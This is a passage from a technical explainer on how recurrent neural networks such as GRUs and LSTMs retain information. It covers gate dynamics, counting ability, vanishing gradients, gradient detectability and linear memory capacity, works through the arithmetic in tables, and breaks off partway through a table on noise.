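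If a GRU's update gate has a constant value z, an input at lag n has the weight (1 − z)·zⁿ. A gate near 1 keeps nearly all of the old state but writes almost none of the new input, and a low gate does the reverse. The weight at lag n is largest when z = n/(n + 1), where it is about 0.37/n. The LSTM in the table has a constant pre-activation of 10 in both its forget and input gates.

| Lag n | Best constant update gate | Largest GRU weight | LSTM weight |
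|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 25% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 0.909 | 3.5% | 99.95% |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.37% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.037% | 95.6% |

These figures make the GRU look worse than it is. The weights it gives past candidates add up to at most 1, so its state is a weighted average of them. An LSTM with the gates in the table keeps nearly a running total, which drifts as described in the previous section. The LSTM's advantage therefore helps only if later candidates are close to zero.

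An input with a small weight isn't necessarily lost, either. In both a GRU with z = 0.99 and an LSTM with f = 0.99 and a constant input gate, an input from 100 steps ago counts 37% as much as a new one. Each input contributes less in the GRU, but larger readout weights can compensate until noise or rounding obscures the contribution. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 0.0039 apart, so the GRU's 0.37% contribution from 100 steps ago is smaller than one rounding step.

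### Opening the gate, then closing it

A GRU can avoid the compromise by changing its gate over time, because 1 − zₖ sets how much it writes at step k, while zₖ₊₁, zₖ₊₂ and so on set how much it keeps afterwards. Suppose the update gate's pre-activation is −5 when an important input arrives and 10 at every later step. The cell writes 99.3% of the candidate, and 98.9% of the candidate remains 100 steps later, compared with 0.37% for the best constant gate.

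*Understanding Feature Selection and Feature Memorization in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2019) tests this ability. At every step the network receives a random information bit, +1 or −1, and a flag, which is raised once at a random step. At the end, the network must output the information bit from that step. The paper proves that a GRU or an LSTM with a single state component can solve this task at any sequence length. A simple RNN with one component fails because it needs a small recurrent weight to suppress noise before the flag and a large one to hold the bit afterwards. With two components it succeeds, using one to load the bit and the other to store it. For the simple RNN, the proofs replace tanh with a straight line cut off at −1 and 1.

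The GRU in the proof has no recurrent weights, just like Su and Kuo's version. Its flag switches the gate between two values. With A = σ(a), where a is the weight on the flag, and with the scale of the inputs left out,

```
no flag:   hₜ = A·hₜ₋₁ + (1 − A)·xₜ
flag:      hₜ = (1 − A)·hₜ₋₁ + A·xₜ
```

For a = 4, A is 0.98, and ten steps after the flag the marked bit has a weight of 0.82. All the other bits together have at most 0.18, so they can't reverse the sign. The marked bit keeps more than half the total weight for 37 steps, so longer sequences need a larger a. In simulations of 20 steps with the flag at step 10, the final states for +1 and −1 stayed clearly apart with a = 4 and overlapped completely with a = 0.5.

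The tie between keeping and writing therefore barely affects a GRU's ability to store one marked item, but it limits the GRU when the same component has to take in a second. An LSTM can leave both its input and forget gates open and add the new value to the old one at full strength. In a GRU, the fraction of the old value removed always equals the fraction of the new value added. A GRU can weight N inputs equally by setting z to (k − 1)/k at the k-th input, but each then has a weight of 1/N, so the result is their mean, which is the same for ten 1s as for a hundred.

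### Counting

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, formalize this limitation as a difference between the cells. They assume that a network performs one update per input symbol and stores its state with finite precision. Under these conditions, an LSTM can count in its cell state, as the previous section noted, but a GRU can't count without bound in a single component, because averaging keeps each component of its state between −1 and 1.

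Two variants support this explanation. Tying an LSTM's input gate to its forget gate, so that i = 1 − f, prevents it from keeping a counter in a single component. A simple RNN can count if it uses max(0, x), which has no upper limit, instead of tanh.

A GRU can still count over a limited range. Weiss and colleagues mention a scheme in which each symbol divides the state by a constant, for example by 2 with z = 0.5 and a candidate of 0. In single precision, a state that starts at 1 reaches zero after 150 halvings. In the full GRU, the reset gate can reverse the division while the state is small, although Weiss and colleagues write that the operation has no inverse. With z near 0 and w_h = 2, each step multiplies the state by about 2r, so a reset gate of 0.25 halves it and one near 1 doubles it. In practice, as they point out, such schemes need exact, intermediate gate values, which are much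 harder to learn and maintain than open or closed gates.

Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU, each with ten hidden units, to recognise strings of n a's followed by n b's, with n up to 100. The LSTM generalised well up to n = 256. The GRU made errors within the training range, accepting strings with one b too many once n exceeded 38. When the strings also ended in n c's and training went up to n = 50, the LSTM was reliable up to n = 100, while the GRU accepted a string with 9 a's, 10 b's and 12 c's.

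On random test strings whose counts differed by a few symbols at most, the LSTM scored 100% and 98.6% on the two languages and the GRU scored 87.0% and 86.9%. If the offsets in the counts were uniformly random integers from −2 to 2, a program that rejected every string would score about 80% and 96%, so the GRU would be only 7 points better than that program on the first language and 9 points worse on the second. The trained LSTM's gates did not saturate fully, so it accumulated small errors and misclassified a string of 1,000 a's and 1,000 b's. *Counting in Language with RNNs* (2018) also found, in separate experiments, that GRUs count less well than LSTMs.

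### What the separation assumes

*On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that finite-precision GRUs are exactly as powerful as finite automata. This alone does not separate them from LSTMs, because at any fixed precision an LSTM also has a finite number of states, and its counter eventually stops growing. Separating the two requires an idealisation in which the LSTM's counter can keep growing.

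*Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (Merrill, 2019) compares the two cells in the limit of ever-larger weights from the previous section, where every gate is 0 or 1 and every candidate is −1 or 1. A component of such a saturated GRU either keeps its value or replaces it, so it can only be −1, 0 or 1. A component of a saturated LSTM can add or subtract 1 at each step, so it can take up to 2n + 1 values after n steps. After 1,000 steps, that is 2,001 values, or about 11 bits, compared with 1.6 bits for the GRU component. *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (Merrill, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) expresses the same difference as space complexity, the number of bits, which stays constant for the GRU and grows with log n for the LSTM.

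The limit on counting in GRUs depends on saturation. A GRU could also count by repeatedly halving a stored value if its precision grew with the sequence, since a floating-point exponent of about log n bits can record n halvings. The saturated theory excludes this because it doesn't allow a gate value of one half. Merrill acknowledges that real networks can learn strategies outside the theory, though noise during training seemed to make this harder. Merrill and colleagues hypothesize that the theory extends to unsaturated networks. Their experiments support this for LSTMs and a related cell, but include no GRU.

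GRUs and LSTMs differ in how much a component can accumulate, but both can keep a value forever when their gates saturate, at z = 1 in a GRU and at f = 1 and i = 0 in an LSTM.

### Gates and eigenvalues near 1

To find how many components of a whole network hold a value for a long time, Can and colleagues studied large, untrained GRUs and LSTMs with random weights and no time-varying input. They calculated the eigenvalues of the one-step Jacobian. A direction whose eigenvalue is near 1 changes little from one step to the next, and they call it a slow mode.

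In a GRU, the number of slow modes depends on the size of the weights in W_z. Large weights produce large pre-activations, which push each update gate z towards 0 or 1. When a gate is exactly 1, its row of the Jacobian has a 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which gives an eigenvalue of exactly 1. In the limit of very large weights and zero bias, half of the update gates equal 1, so half of the eigenvalues do too. The forget gate has a similar effect in an LSTM, where the number of eigenvalues at 1 approaches half the number of cell-state components. This is consistent with Su and Kuo's view that the two gates play the same role.

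But an eigenvalue near 1 at one step doesn't guarantee a long memory. If every update gate were randomly reset to 1 or 0 with equal probability at each step, about half the eigenvalues would always be 1, but a stored value would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten steps. Slow modes retain information only if the same gates stay open. For networks that keep changing, Can and colleagues counted the eigenvalues within 0.05 of 1. That range includes 0.95, which corresponds to a half-life of only 13.5 steps.

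At a resting state the gates are constant, so the eigenvalues are more informative. According to the theory, all nonzero resting states of these random GRUs are unstable, but for some of them the largest eigenvalue approaches 1 exponentially as the weights in W_z grow, so disturbances neither grow nor fade quickly. *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (2020) finds that this near-balance, called marginal stability, holds over a wide range of parameters without the fine tuning it usually requires. It can produce a line attractor, a continuous line of resting states along which a network can store a graded value, whereas a latched tanh unit can hold only a few values.

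The tie between writing and keeping reappears in the condition for small disturbances around zero to fade. Let a_h be the spectral radius of the random candidate matrix, W_h in the GRU and W_c in the LSTM. The conditions that Can and colleagues derive are

```
GRU:    z + (1 − z)·r·a_h < 1
LSTM:   f + i·o·a_h < 1
```

In the GRU, the factor 1 − z cancels out of the stability condition and leaves r·a_h < 1, so the update gate doesn't affect whether zero is stable. In the LSTM, when the forget gate is higher, weaker feedback is enough to make zero unstable. The table shows the largest a_h that still lets small values fade when the reset, input and output gates are all 0.5.

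| Update or forget gate | Limit on a_h in a GRU | Limit on a_h in an LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.04 |

Lowering the input gate to 0.01 can restore the limit of 2 in an LSTM with a forget gate of 0.99. In a GRU, 1 − z automatically has that value when z is 0.99. Raising only the forget gate's bias can therefore make an LSTM amplify small values as well as keep them longer, while raising the update gate's bias in a GRU only makes its state change more slowly.

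Can and colleagues also trained GRUs from different starting weights on a task with long-range dependencies. GRUs with larger initial weights in W_z trained faster and reached higher accuracy. They call these results very preliminary and did not track how the eigenvalues changed during training.

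## Is memory decay the same thing as the vanishing gradient?

Memory decay is the fading of an input's effect on the state as a network with fixed weights runs forward. The vanishing gradient is a problem in training, where the gradient from an error at a late step becomes very small by the time it reaches much earlier steps, so it barely corrects how the weights handled those inputs. Both depend on how strongly an early state influences a later one. In a linear cell with one component they follow the same formula, but in other networks they can differ.

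### How the error travels back

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from their targets. Gradient descent changes each weight by a small amount, opposite in sign to the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every time step, so each weight's derivative has one term per time step. Backpropagation through time computes these terms from the last time step back to the first.

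Take the scalar cell with w = 0.5 and inputs 8, 2, 1, whose states are 8, 6 and 4. Suppose the final state should have been 3 and the loss is ½(h₃ − 3)². If gₖ is the derivative of the loss with respect to hₖ, then

```
g₃ = h₃ − 3 = 1
g₂ = w·g₃ = 0.5
g₁ = w·g₂ = 0.25
```

At step k the weight multiplies hₖ₋₁, so that step adds gₖ·hₖ₋₁ to the derivative with respect to w:

```
dL/dw = g₃·h₂ + g₂·h₁ + g₁·h₀ = 1×6 + 0.5×8 + 0.25×0 = 10
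```

Differentiating h₃ = 8w² + 2w + 1 directly gives 16w + 2, which is also 10 at w = 0.5. Backpropagating the error from step 3 to step 1 multiplies it by w² = 0.25, the same factor by which the forward pass reduces the first input's contribution to h₃.

With many components, the product of Jacobians takes the place of w². Call it P = Jₜ · … · Jₖ₊₁. A small change δₖ in the state at step k and an error gₜ at step t travel as follows:

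```
forward:    δₜ = P δₖ
backward:   gₖ = Pᵀ gₜ = Jₖ₊₁ᵀ · … · Jₜᵀ gₜ
```

For the simple RNN, the gradient of the loss at step t is then

```
∂Lₜ/∂W = Σₖ (Dₖ gₖ) hₖ₋₁ᵀ        (k from 1 to t)
```

P and Pᵀ have the same singular values, so the maximum growth of a change going forward equals the maximum growth of an error going back, but the directions of maximum growth differ. In the earlier matrix with 0.9 twice on the diagonal and 5 in the corner, an input to the second component reaches the first at 19.4 times its size after ten steps. If the loss depends only on the second component, the error shrinks to 35% over the same ten steps back. The state still contains the amplified input in its first component, but the gradient doesn't reflect it because that component doesn't affect the loss.

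### Exact conditions for vanishing

When the gradient vanishes, the terms of this sum that come from distant steps become negligible next to the recent ones. The total gradient can therefore stay large while the network learns only short-lag dependencies. A higher learning rate doesn't help, because it multiplies all the terms equally.

Hochreiter makes this point in *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* and restates an analysis from a 1991 diploma thesis. In that analysis, each step along any path through the units multiplies the error by one weight and one slope of the activation function. The logistic sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, so the error shrinks exponentially along any path whose weights are all below 4 in absolute value.

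The total error can grow even when the error along each path shrinks, because the number of paths also grows exponentially. Suppose 200 logistic units have weights of 1 and biases that keep them at their steepest point. At each step, the error along each path shrinks to a quarter, but there are 200 times as many paths, so the total error can grow 50-fold. Hochreiter's bound on the total error therefore needs the stricter condition that all weights are below 4/n in absolute value, where n is the number of units. For 200 units, this means below 0.02. The total error then shrinks at least exponentially.

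The 1994 theorem that robust latching makes the derivative vanish also has an exact condition, that the state stay within a particular region around a hyperbolic attractor. Bengio and colleagues call an attractor, such as a resting state, hyperbolic if all eigenvalues of the Jacobian there are below 1 in absolute value. In the region around it, the Jacobian over any number of further steps also has all its eigenvalues below 1 in absolute value, and the derivative of a later state with respect to an earlier one goes to zero exponentially. In the rest of the attractor's basin, the set of states that lead to it, small disturbances can grow and erase the bit. Such a network can therefore store a bit robustly or pass a usable gradient back over long lags, but not both.

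*On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2013) gives separate conditions for linear and nonlinear networks. In a linear network, the gradient terms from distant time steps vanish if the spectral radius of the recurrent weight matrix W is below 1, and they can explode only if it is above 1. In a nonlinear network, they vanish if the largest singular value of W is below 1/γ, where γ is the steepest slope of the activation function (1 for tanh and 0.25 for the logistic sigmoid).

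| Network | Sufficient condition for vanishing | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic units, n of them | All weights below 4/n in absolute value | Weight size |
| Network latched to a hyperbolic attractor | State stays in the region described above | Eigenvalues of multi-step Jacobians |
| Linear network | Spectral radius of W below 1 | Eigenvalues of W |
| Nonlinear network with slopes up to γ | Spectral norm of W below 1/γ | Singular values of W |

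Eigenvalues and singular values are easy to confuse. In a 2012 version of the paper, Pascanu and colleagues stated the nonlinear condition in terms of the largest eigenvalue, although their proof used the norm. The two-unit tanh network of Yildiz and colleagues has a spectral radius of 0.977, but an error can still grow as it is propagated back through it. A strong constant input can saturate the first unit, and a constant input of 0.012 can hold the second at zero. The second unit's weight on itself is 1.1, so in this state an error grows by about 10% with each step back.

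Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, describe the gradient as vanishing whenever the spectral radius of the Jacobian stays below some constant smaller than 1. That is right if the same Jacobian applies at every step, but it can fail if the Jacobians differ. Consider

```
A = | 0  2 |        B = | 0  0 |
    | 0  0 |            | 2  0 |
```

All eigenvalues of both matrices are zero, so applying either one twice turns any vector into zero. But alternating them turns (0, 1) into (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0).

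The four conditions guarantee a vanishing gradient, but the gradient can also vanish in a network that doesn't meet them. For example, a tanh unit with a weight of 3 has a weight norm well above 1, yet near its resting state an error shrinks by 97% per step. Larger weights saturate the units, as Hochreiter also notes, so increasing the weights isn't a reliable way to keep the gradient from vanishing.

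### A training problem and a property of trained networks

Su and Kuo separate their analysis from work on vanishing and exploding gradients because those problems occur during training, whereas memory analysis concerns a trained network. The distinction is sound in that a network can forget without any gradient at all. Echo state networks, for example, never need to pass an error back through time. As Pascanu and colleagues point out in the 2012 version of their paper, these networks still handle long lags poorly because a spectral radius below 1 makes the influence of past inputs decay exponentially.

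A cell can also retain its input when the gradient is zero. To save computation, many training programs stop passing the error back after a fixed number of steps, say 50. The gradient for longer lags is then exactly zero, but the forward pass is unchanged, so a cell with a half-life of 700 steps still retains 95% of its input from 50 steps ago.

Changing only the training procedure can also show that a network's state equation is capable of memory that ordinary training fails to find. Pascanu and colleagues used a task in which a long stream of symbols contains an A or a B near the beginning and another near the middle, and the network must report their order at the end. Beyond 20 steps, ordinary gradient descent failed, with or without clipping, which limits the size of the gradient to prevent explosions. They then added a penalty for changes in the size of the error as it passed back from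 one step to the next. With clipping and this penalty, training succeeded every time on sequences of up to 200 steps, and the trained networks also worked on sequences up to twice as long as those in training.

Memory decay and the vanishing gradient nevertheless have related causes. In trained and untrained networks alike, the gradient contains the same Jacobians as the network's response to a small change in an old input. Memory decay can also persist through training. If the initial weights make old inputs fade, the error from a late step hardly reaches the steps that should have stored them, so training does little to change those weights. Hochreiter notes that with logistic units this is especially likely at the start of training, when weights are small.

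Su and Kuo's test of forgetting depends on training. They trained a one-cell LSTM on sequences of B's that might contain a single A, and its task was to indicate at the end whether an A had appeared. With sequences of length 60, the LSTM's training loss stopped falling, while the loss of their extended LSTM, which has trainable scaling factors, fell to zero. They conclude that the LSTM starts to forget at 60 steps.

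An LSTM can do this task with hand-set weights. If it writes only when it sees the A and its forget gate has a pre-activation of 10, it keeps 99.7% of the written value after 60 steps. The training data also had one example for each position of the A and only one without an A. At a length of 60, a network that always answers yes is right on 60 of 61 examples, which leaves little error for training to correct. The plateau is better evidence that this training run failed to find a long memory than that the cell can't hold one.

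### A bit that outlasts its gradient

The latching unit hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁ + xₜ) keeps its stored sign even though the gradient vanishes. Pascanu and colleagues infer from a vanishing Jacobian product that the later state no longer depends on the earlier one. That inference holds for changes to the earlier state that are too small to move it into a different basin of attraction, but not for a change that reverses the stored sign.

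The same unit has an exploding gradient when its state is exactly zero, which is the boundary between the basins of its two resting states. Without input, the derivative there exceeds a million after 20 steps.

Bengio and colleagues tested whether gradient descent could learn to set such a latch. They used one tanh unit and let training adjust its first three inputs. Noise followed until step 20, when the state had to be near 0.8 for one class and −0.8 for the other. Training rarely converged when the noise was strong or the initial recurrent weight was small. In a separate experiment with an initial weight of 1.25 and a noise variance of 0.2, convergence became extremely difficult as the sequences got longer.

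This fits their theorem, but the vanishing gradient may not explain all the failures. At a weight of 1.25, a constant push of 0.08 is enough to eventually reverse the stored sign. Noise with a variance of 0.2 has a typical size of 0.45, so unless training raised the weight, the noise could erase the bit.

Hochreiter makes a case for treating the two problems as one. If H is the entropy of the state, a measure of how widely its possible values are spread, then

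```
H(hₜ) ≤ H(hₜ₋₁) + average of log |det Jₜ|
```

The determinant, det J, is the factor by which a step scales volumes in the state space. Hochreiter argues that resistance to noise requires |det J| ≤ 1, that the factor is usually below 1 in practice, and that information therefore vanishes from the state along with the gradient. Preventing this would require a determinant of exactly 1.

The latching unit is a counterexample. Its determinant is 0.17 near its resting states, so the entropy falls by about 2.6 bits per step without limit. The spread of values around each resting state shrinks, but the stored bit, which is the choice between the two resting states, stays intact. A determinant of 1 also doesn't protect every input. The matrix diag(2, 0.5) has a determinant of 1, but an input to its second component falls to a billionth of its size in 30 steps.

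### Long memories make the weights sensitive

Even if no gradient vanishes, a long memory can be hard to learn. Zucchet and Orvieto trace this to the repeated use of the same weights. A small change in w changes every step, and a cell with a long memory accumulates the effects of many steps, which they call the curse of memory.

The scalar linear cell with u = 1 makes the effect easy to calculate. For a long input sequence,

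```
hₜ      = Σₙ wⁿ · xₜ₋ₙ            (n from 0)
dhₜ/dw  = Σₙ n · wⁿ⁻¹ · xₜ₋ₙ      (n from 1)
```

An input at lag n has been multiplied by w a total of n times, which is where the extra factor n comes from. The most recent input always has the largest weight in the memory, whereas in the sensitivity an older input does. For w = 0.99, the largest weight in the sensitivity is about 37, at lags of 99 and 100.

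If the inputs are white, meaning independent of one another with mean 0, and have variance 1, the variances are

```
state:         1 / (1 − w²)
sensitivity:   (1 + w²) / (1 − w²)³
```

| Weight w | Variance of the state | Variance of its sensitivity to w | Typical shift when w rises by 0.0001, relative to the state's typical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 3 | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 264 | 0.07% |
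| 0.99 | 50 | 251,000 | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 500 | 250 million | 7% |

When w rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the variance of the state grows by a factor of ten and the variance of its sensitivity by a factor of nearly a thousand. Correlated inputs increase both variances further. With w = 0.99 and a correlation that falls by a factor of 0.9 per step, Zucchet and Orvieto's general formulas give a variance of 870 for the state and 4.7 million for the sensitivity.

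The state's sensitivity to w can become large without an exploding gradient in the usual sense. The derivative of one state with respect to the state n steps earlier is wⁿ, which never exceeds 1 here. At w = 1 it is 1 at every lag, so an error neither shrinks nor grows as it propagates back. Yet after 1,000 steps of white input, the variance of the state's sensitivity to w is about 333 million. Orthogonal matrices have the same weakness in higher dimensions. They keep the error's length constant, but Zucchet and Orvieto warn that their weights may still be hard to learn.

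The practical difficulty is choosing a learning rate. Suppose a scalar cell is trained to imitate another with w = 0.99, and the loss is half the average squared difference between their states. At the correct weight, the curvature of the loss equals the variance of the sensitivity, about 251,000. Plain gradient descent is stable there only if its learning rate is below 2 divided by the curvature, or 0.000008. The loss is much flatter far from the solution. At w = 0.5 its derivative is only −3, so a step at that learning rate moves the weight by about 0.00002.

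Zucchet and Orvieto ran a larger version of this experiment. The target came from a random linear network with ten state components, and they set the length of its memory by changing the size of its eigenvalues. A fully connected linear RNN with 64 components did worse as the target's memory grew. A linear recurrent unit (LRU), in which the state components don't feed into one another, did far better with about a tenth of the parameters.

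Most of the improvement came from restricting the recurrent matrix to small blocks along its diagonal, which slightly reduces what a network can express. The loss's curvature was about as large as with full connections, but the directions of greatest curvature each involved only a few parameters. Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter separately, could therefore take small steps for those parameters and larger ones for the rest.

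Gates reduce the sensitivity in another way. A sigmoid's slope is f(1 − f), so changes in its pre-activation have less effect on the gate as f approaches 1. If f replaces w in the scalar cell, the typical sensitivity to f rises from 16 to 500 between f = 0.9 and f = 0.99, but the typical sensitivity to the pre-activation rises only from 1.5 to 5. In a GRU, the factor 1 − z also shrinks the incoming values as the memory gets longer.

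Zucchet and Orvieto measured gradients in untrained four-layer networks given English text as input. In networks with GRU layers whose biases set their time scales, the gradient's size stayed constant as the time scales grew, and preliminary experiments with LSTMs showed the same trend. In networks with linear recurrent layers and no safeguards against such growth, the gradient grew steeply. These measurements support the theory at the start of training, but they provide little evidence about how much a trained network can retain, which Zucchet and Orvieto explicitly leave outside their analysis.

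### When is a distant gradient detectable?

Training estimates the gradient from a limited number of examples, so noise can hide the signal from a distant step even when that signal is present on average. *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (Livi, 2026; first released December 2025, revised August 2026) examines how many training sequences are needed to detect it.

The study compares a GRU, an LSTM and three simplified gated networks, each with 256 units. Of the simplified networks, one has a constant gate, one has a single gate that all units share, and one has a separate gate for each unit. Each network received sequences of 1,536 random vectors. Its target was a weighted sum of one fixed projection of the inputs from 64, 128, 256, 384, 512 and 768 steps earlier, plus noise. The weights fell from 0.60 at lag 64 to 0.16 at lag 768.

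Livi trained each network on 8,000 sequences with the AdamW optimizer and repeated the training from five random starts. Livi then took the measurements on 12,000 new sequences, with the trained weights fixed. A gradient measured after training doesn't fit neatly into either of Su and Kuo's categories.

For every unit and lag, Livi calculated an effective learning rate from two factors:

- The transport factor estimates how much of an error at a unit reaches the same unit a given number of steps earlier. It consists of the product of the unit's gates and a first-order correction for the effect of the recurrent weights on the gates.
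- The optimiser's step size describes how strongly AdamW scales the updates associated with that unit.

Summing the absolute values over all units gives one number per lag, which Livi calls the envelope. The study measured it at 192 lags from 4 to 768 and fitted exponential and power-law curves. An exponential envelope halves each time the lag grows by a fixed number of steps, while a power-law envelope shrinks by the same fraction each time the lag doubles.

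| Network | Better-fitting simple curve | Envelope at lag 768 relative to lag 64, from the fit | Longest detectable lag with 25,600 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant gate | Exponential, half-life 14 steps | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 316 |
| Shared gate | Exponential, half-life 10 steps | 2 × 10⁻²² | 162 |
| One gate per unit | Power law, exponent −1.51 | 2% | 687 |
| GRU | Power law, exponent −0.95 | 9% | 763 |
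| LSTM | Exponential, half-life about 170 steps | about 6% | 768 |

Doubling the lag roughly halves the GRU's envelope. The LSTM's decay lies between exponential and power-law decay. A simple exponential fits its curve better than a simple power law, but Livi considers the best description to be a power law with a gradual cutoff at around 300 steps.

These shapes may come from differences in the time scales of individual units. With a constant or shared gate, all units have nearly the same time scale, while the GRU's units cover a wide range. Most of the LSTM's units lose their gradient within a few steps, but a small number keep it for a very long time.

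The number of sequences needed to detect a lag grows as the envelope shrinks. In Livi's theory,

```
N ∝ envelope^(−κ),   where κ = α / (α − 1)
```

The number α describes how often extreme values occur in the noise. For Gaussian noise, α and κ are both 2, so halving the signal quadruples the number of sequences needed. With a constant gate, 100 extra steps of lag would then multiply that number by about 22,000. For the GRU, doubling the lag would multiply it by 3.7. When extreme values are more common, α is lower and a weaker signal requires even more sequences. At the lowest α that Livi measured for the GRU, about 1.64, halving the signal multiplies the number needed by nearly six.

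A lag counted as detectable if its signal exceeded the noise by a factor of 20. With a constant or shared gate, no lag was detectable until there were about 800 sequences, and the detectable range then grew slowly. The GRU and the LSTM had practically no detectable lags below a critical number of sequences and nearly the full range above it. The longest lag tested was 768, so the last column of the table doesn't give an upper limit for the LSTM.

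These results support the general link between slow decay and detectability, but the envelope alone doesn't explain them. The constant-gate network's envelope falls to about two ten-millionths of its initial value by lag 316. If the noise had stayed the same, 25,600 sequences would have been far too few to detect the signal. But the noise also fell steeply with the lag, although the theory assumes it stays within fixed bounds. Low noise also explains why the LSTM reached the end of the range even though its envelope decayed faster than the GRU's at long lags. At lag 768, the LSTM's noise was less than a thousandth of the GRU's.

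The GRU and the LSTM also started training with different gate values, which weakens the comparison between them. The GRU's gates initially kept about 95% of the old state per step, a half-life of 13.5 steps on the direct path, while the LSTM's kept only 50%, a half-life of 1 step. Livi acknowledges that the LSTM's curve depends on this choice, so the experiment doesn't show that memory generally decays more slowly in GRUs.

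The envelope also measures the transport of gradients, which isn't the same as retained input. The optimiser partly determines the envelope's shape but plays no part in a trained network's response to its inputs. In the GRU, AdamW amplified the envelope about 14,000-fold at short lags and 50,000-fold at lag 768, so the gates alone would have produced a steeper curve.

The transport factors also track an error only from a unit back to itself. Livi compared them with the corresponding entries of the full Jacobian product and found closely matching decay profiles, but neither calculation includes the entries that link different units. In the chain from the section on linear networks, no component keeps its own value, so the same-unit entries would all be zero, even though an input survives for 99 steps. The calculation would also miss a latched bit, because its derivatives vanish while the bit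 remains.

Livi calls detectability necessary but not sufficient for learning, and does not claim that the networks fitted the task well. A detectable gradient at lag 768 is therefore not evidence that the output depends on the input from 768 steps ago. Testing this would require replacing that input in the trained network and measuring how much the output changes.

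## How many past inputs can the state hold at once?

After 100 steps, a scalar linear cell with w = 0.999 still retains about 90% of an input. By then its state, a single number, also includes 100 later inputs, and a weighted sum cannot recover 101 independent values from one number. The rate at which one input's trace shrinks therefore does not determine how many inputs we can recover together.

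### Linear memory capacity

Jaeger proposed a measure for the second question in 2001 and restates it in *A tutorial on training recurrent neural networks*. Feed the network independent random inputs. For each lag n, find the weighted sum of state components that best reproduces the input from n steps ago. Then

```
m(n) = squared correlation between xₜ₋ₙ and its best linear reconstruction from hₜ
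MC   = m(0) + m(1) + m(2) + …
```

The number m(n) is the share, from 0 to 1, of the old input's variance that the state accounts for. The sum of m(n) over the lags is the memory capacity, MC. Jaeger starts the sum at lag 1, but *Memory of recurrent networks* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2023) and the calculations below start it at lag 0.

A network with N state components has a capacity of at most N. A linear transformation can make the components uncorrelated, each with variance 1, without changing what a linear readout can recover. Then m(n) is the sum of N squared correlations, one between each component and the input at lag n. Because the inputs are independent, the shares of one component's variance that they explain add up to at most 1, so the total across all N components is at most N.

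This argument also covers nonlinear networks. In a linear network without noise, every component consists entirely of past inputs, so the shares add up to 1 and the capacity is N, provided the components carry N different mixtures. Random weights meet this condition with probability one, but the matrix W = 0.995·I does not. With one input channel, every state component holds a multiple of the same sum, so a 200-unit network has a capacity of 1, even though each input has a half-life of 138 steps.

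The score also depends on whether the inputs are independent. If the correlation between two inputs is multiplied by 0.9 for each step between them, a cell with w = 0 scores 5.3 even though it keeps only the current input, because that input can be used to estimate earlier ones.

### One number, one input's worth

For the scalar linear cell with u = 1 and inputs of variance 1, the calculation takes three lines:

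```
covariance of hₜ and xₜ₋ₙ:   wⁿ
variance of hₜ:              1 / (1 − w²)
m(n) = (1 − w²) · w²ⁿ
```

Summing w²ⁿ over all lags gives 1/(1 − w²), so MC = 1 for every w between 0 and 1. A slower decay spreads the same capacity over more inputs.

| Weight w | m at lag 0 | m at lag 10 | m at lag 50 | m at lag 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | practically nothing | practically nothing | practically nothing |
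| 0.9 | 19% | 2.3% | 0.0005% | practically nothing |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.73% | 0.27% |
| 0.999 | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.18% | 0.16% |

At lag 50, the cell with w = 0.99 does better than the one with w = 0.999, even though the cell with w = 0.999 keeps more of the input. The best w² for lag n is n/(n + 1), which is also the best value for a GRU's constant update gate.

The limit applies to linear readouts. If w = 0.5 and every input is 0 or 1, the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1 leaves a state of 1.625, which is 1.101 in binary. The digits, read from the left, are the inputs from newest to oldest. A readout that can extract binary digits therefore recovers the whole history until the precision runs out, after about 24 inputs in single precision, even though the cell's linear capacity is still 1.

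### Spreading the capacity over lags

A linear network with N components has a total memory capacity of N, spread across different lags. Jaeger proved that such a network never recalls a longer lag better than a shorter one. A chain recalls the last N inputs perfectly and nothing older.

Connecting the end of the chain to its start makes a ring. Each value returns to the entry point after N steps at wᴺ times its size, and a new input is added to it. The ring therefore behaves like N scalar cells, each of which receives one input every N steps, and m is 1 − w²ᴺ for each of the first N lags. With 400 components and w = 0.99, m is 99.97% for each of these lags. With w = 0.999, it is only 55% for the first 400 lags, 25% for the next 400 and 11% for the 400 after that. In Jaeger's simulation of a 400-unit network with a nearly orthogonal matrix and a spectral radius of 0.999, recall likewise has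 a long tail but is only about 0.5 even for the most recent inputs.

A linear readout can usually recover less of the past input from nonlinear units than from linear ones. With tanh, part of each state component's variance comes from powers and products of past inputs, which the readout can't separate into individual inputs. Jaeger trained a 20-unit tanh network to reproduce inputs with a variance of 0.083. At a lag of 16 steps, the mean squared error was 0.040. Cutting the input weights from 0.1 to 0.001 kept the units on the straight part of the tanh curve and lowered the error to 0.000034. Signals this small are easy to read only in a network without noise.

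### What noise destroys

Larger readout weights can make up for a small trace, as in the GRU, but they amplify any noise in the state by the same factor. White, Lee and Sompolinsky (2004), in *Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks*, add independent noise of variance ε to every component at every step. For a chain with link weight g, their formula amounts to

```
m(n) = g²ⁿ / (g²ⁿ + ε·(1 + g² + … + g²ⁿ))        for n < N
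```

The table shows the result for an input from 49 steps ago with ε = 0.0001, which makes the noise added at each step typically 1% of the size of an input.

| Link weight g | Size of the trace | Readout weight needed without noise | m without noise | m with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.00002 | 56,000 | 100% | 0.0001% |
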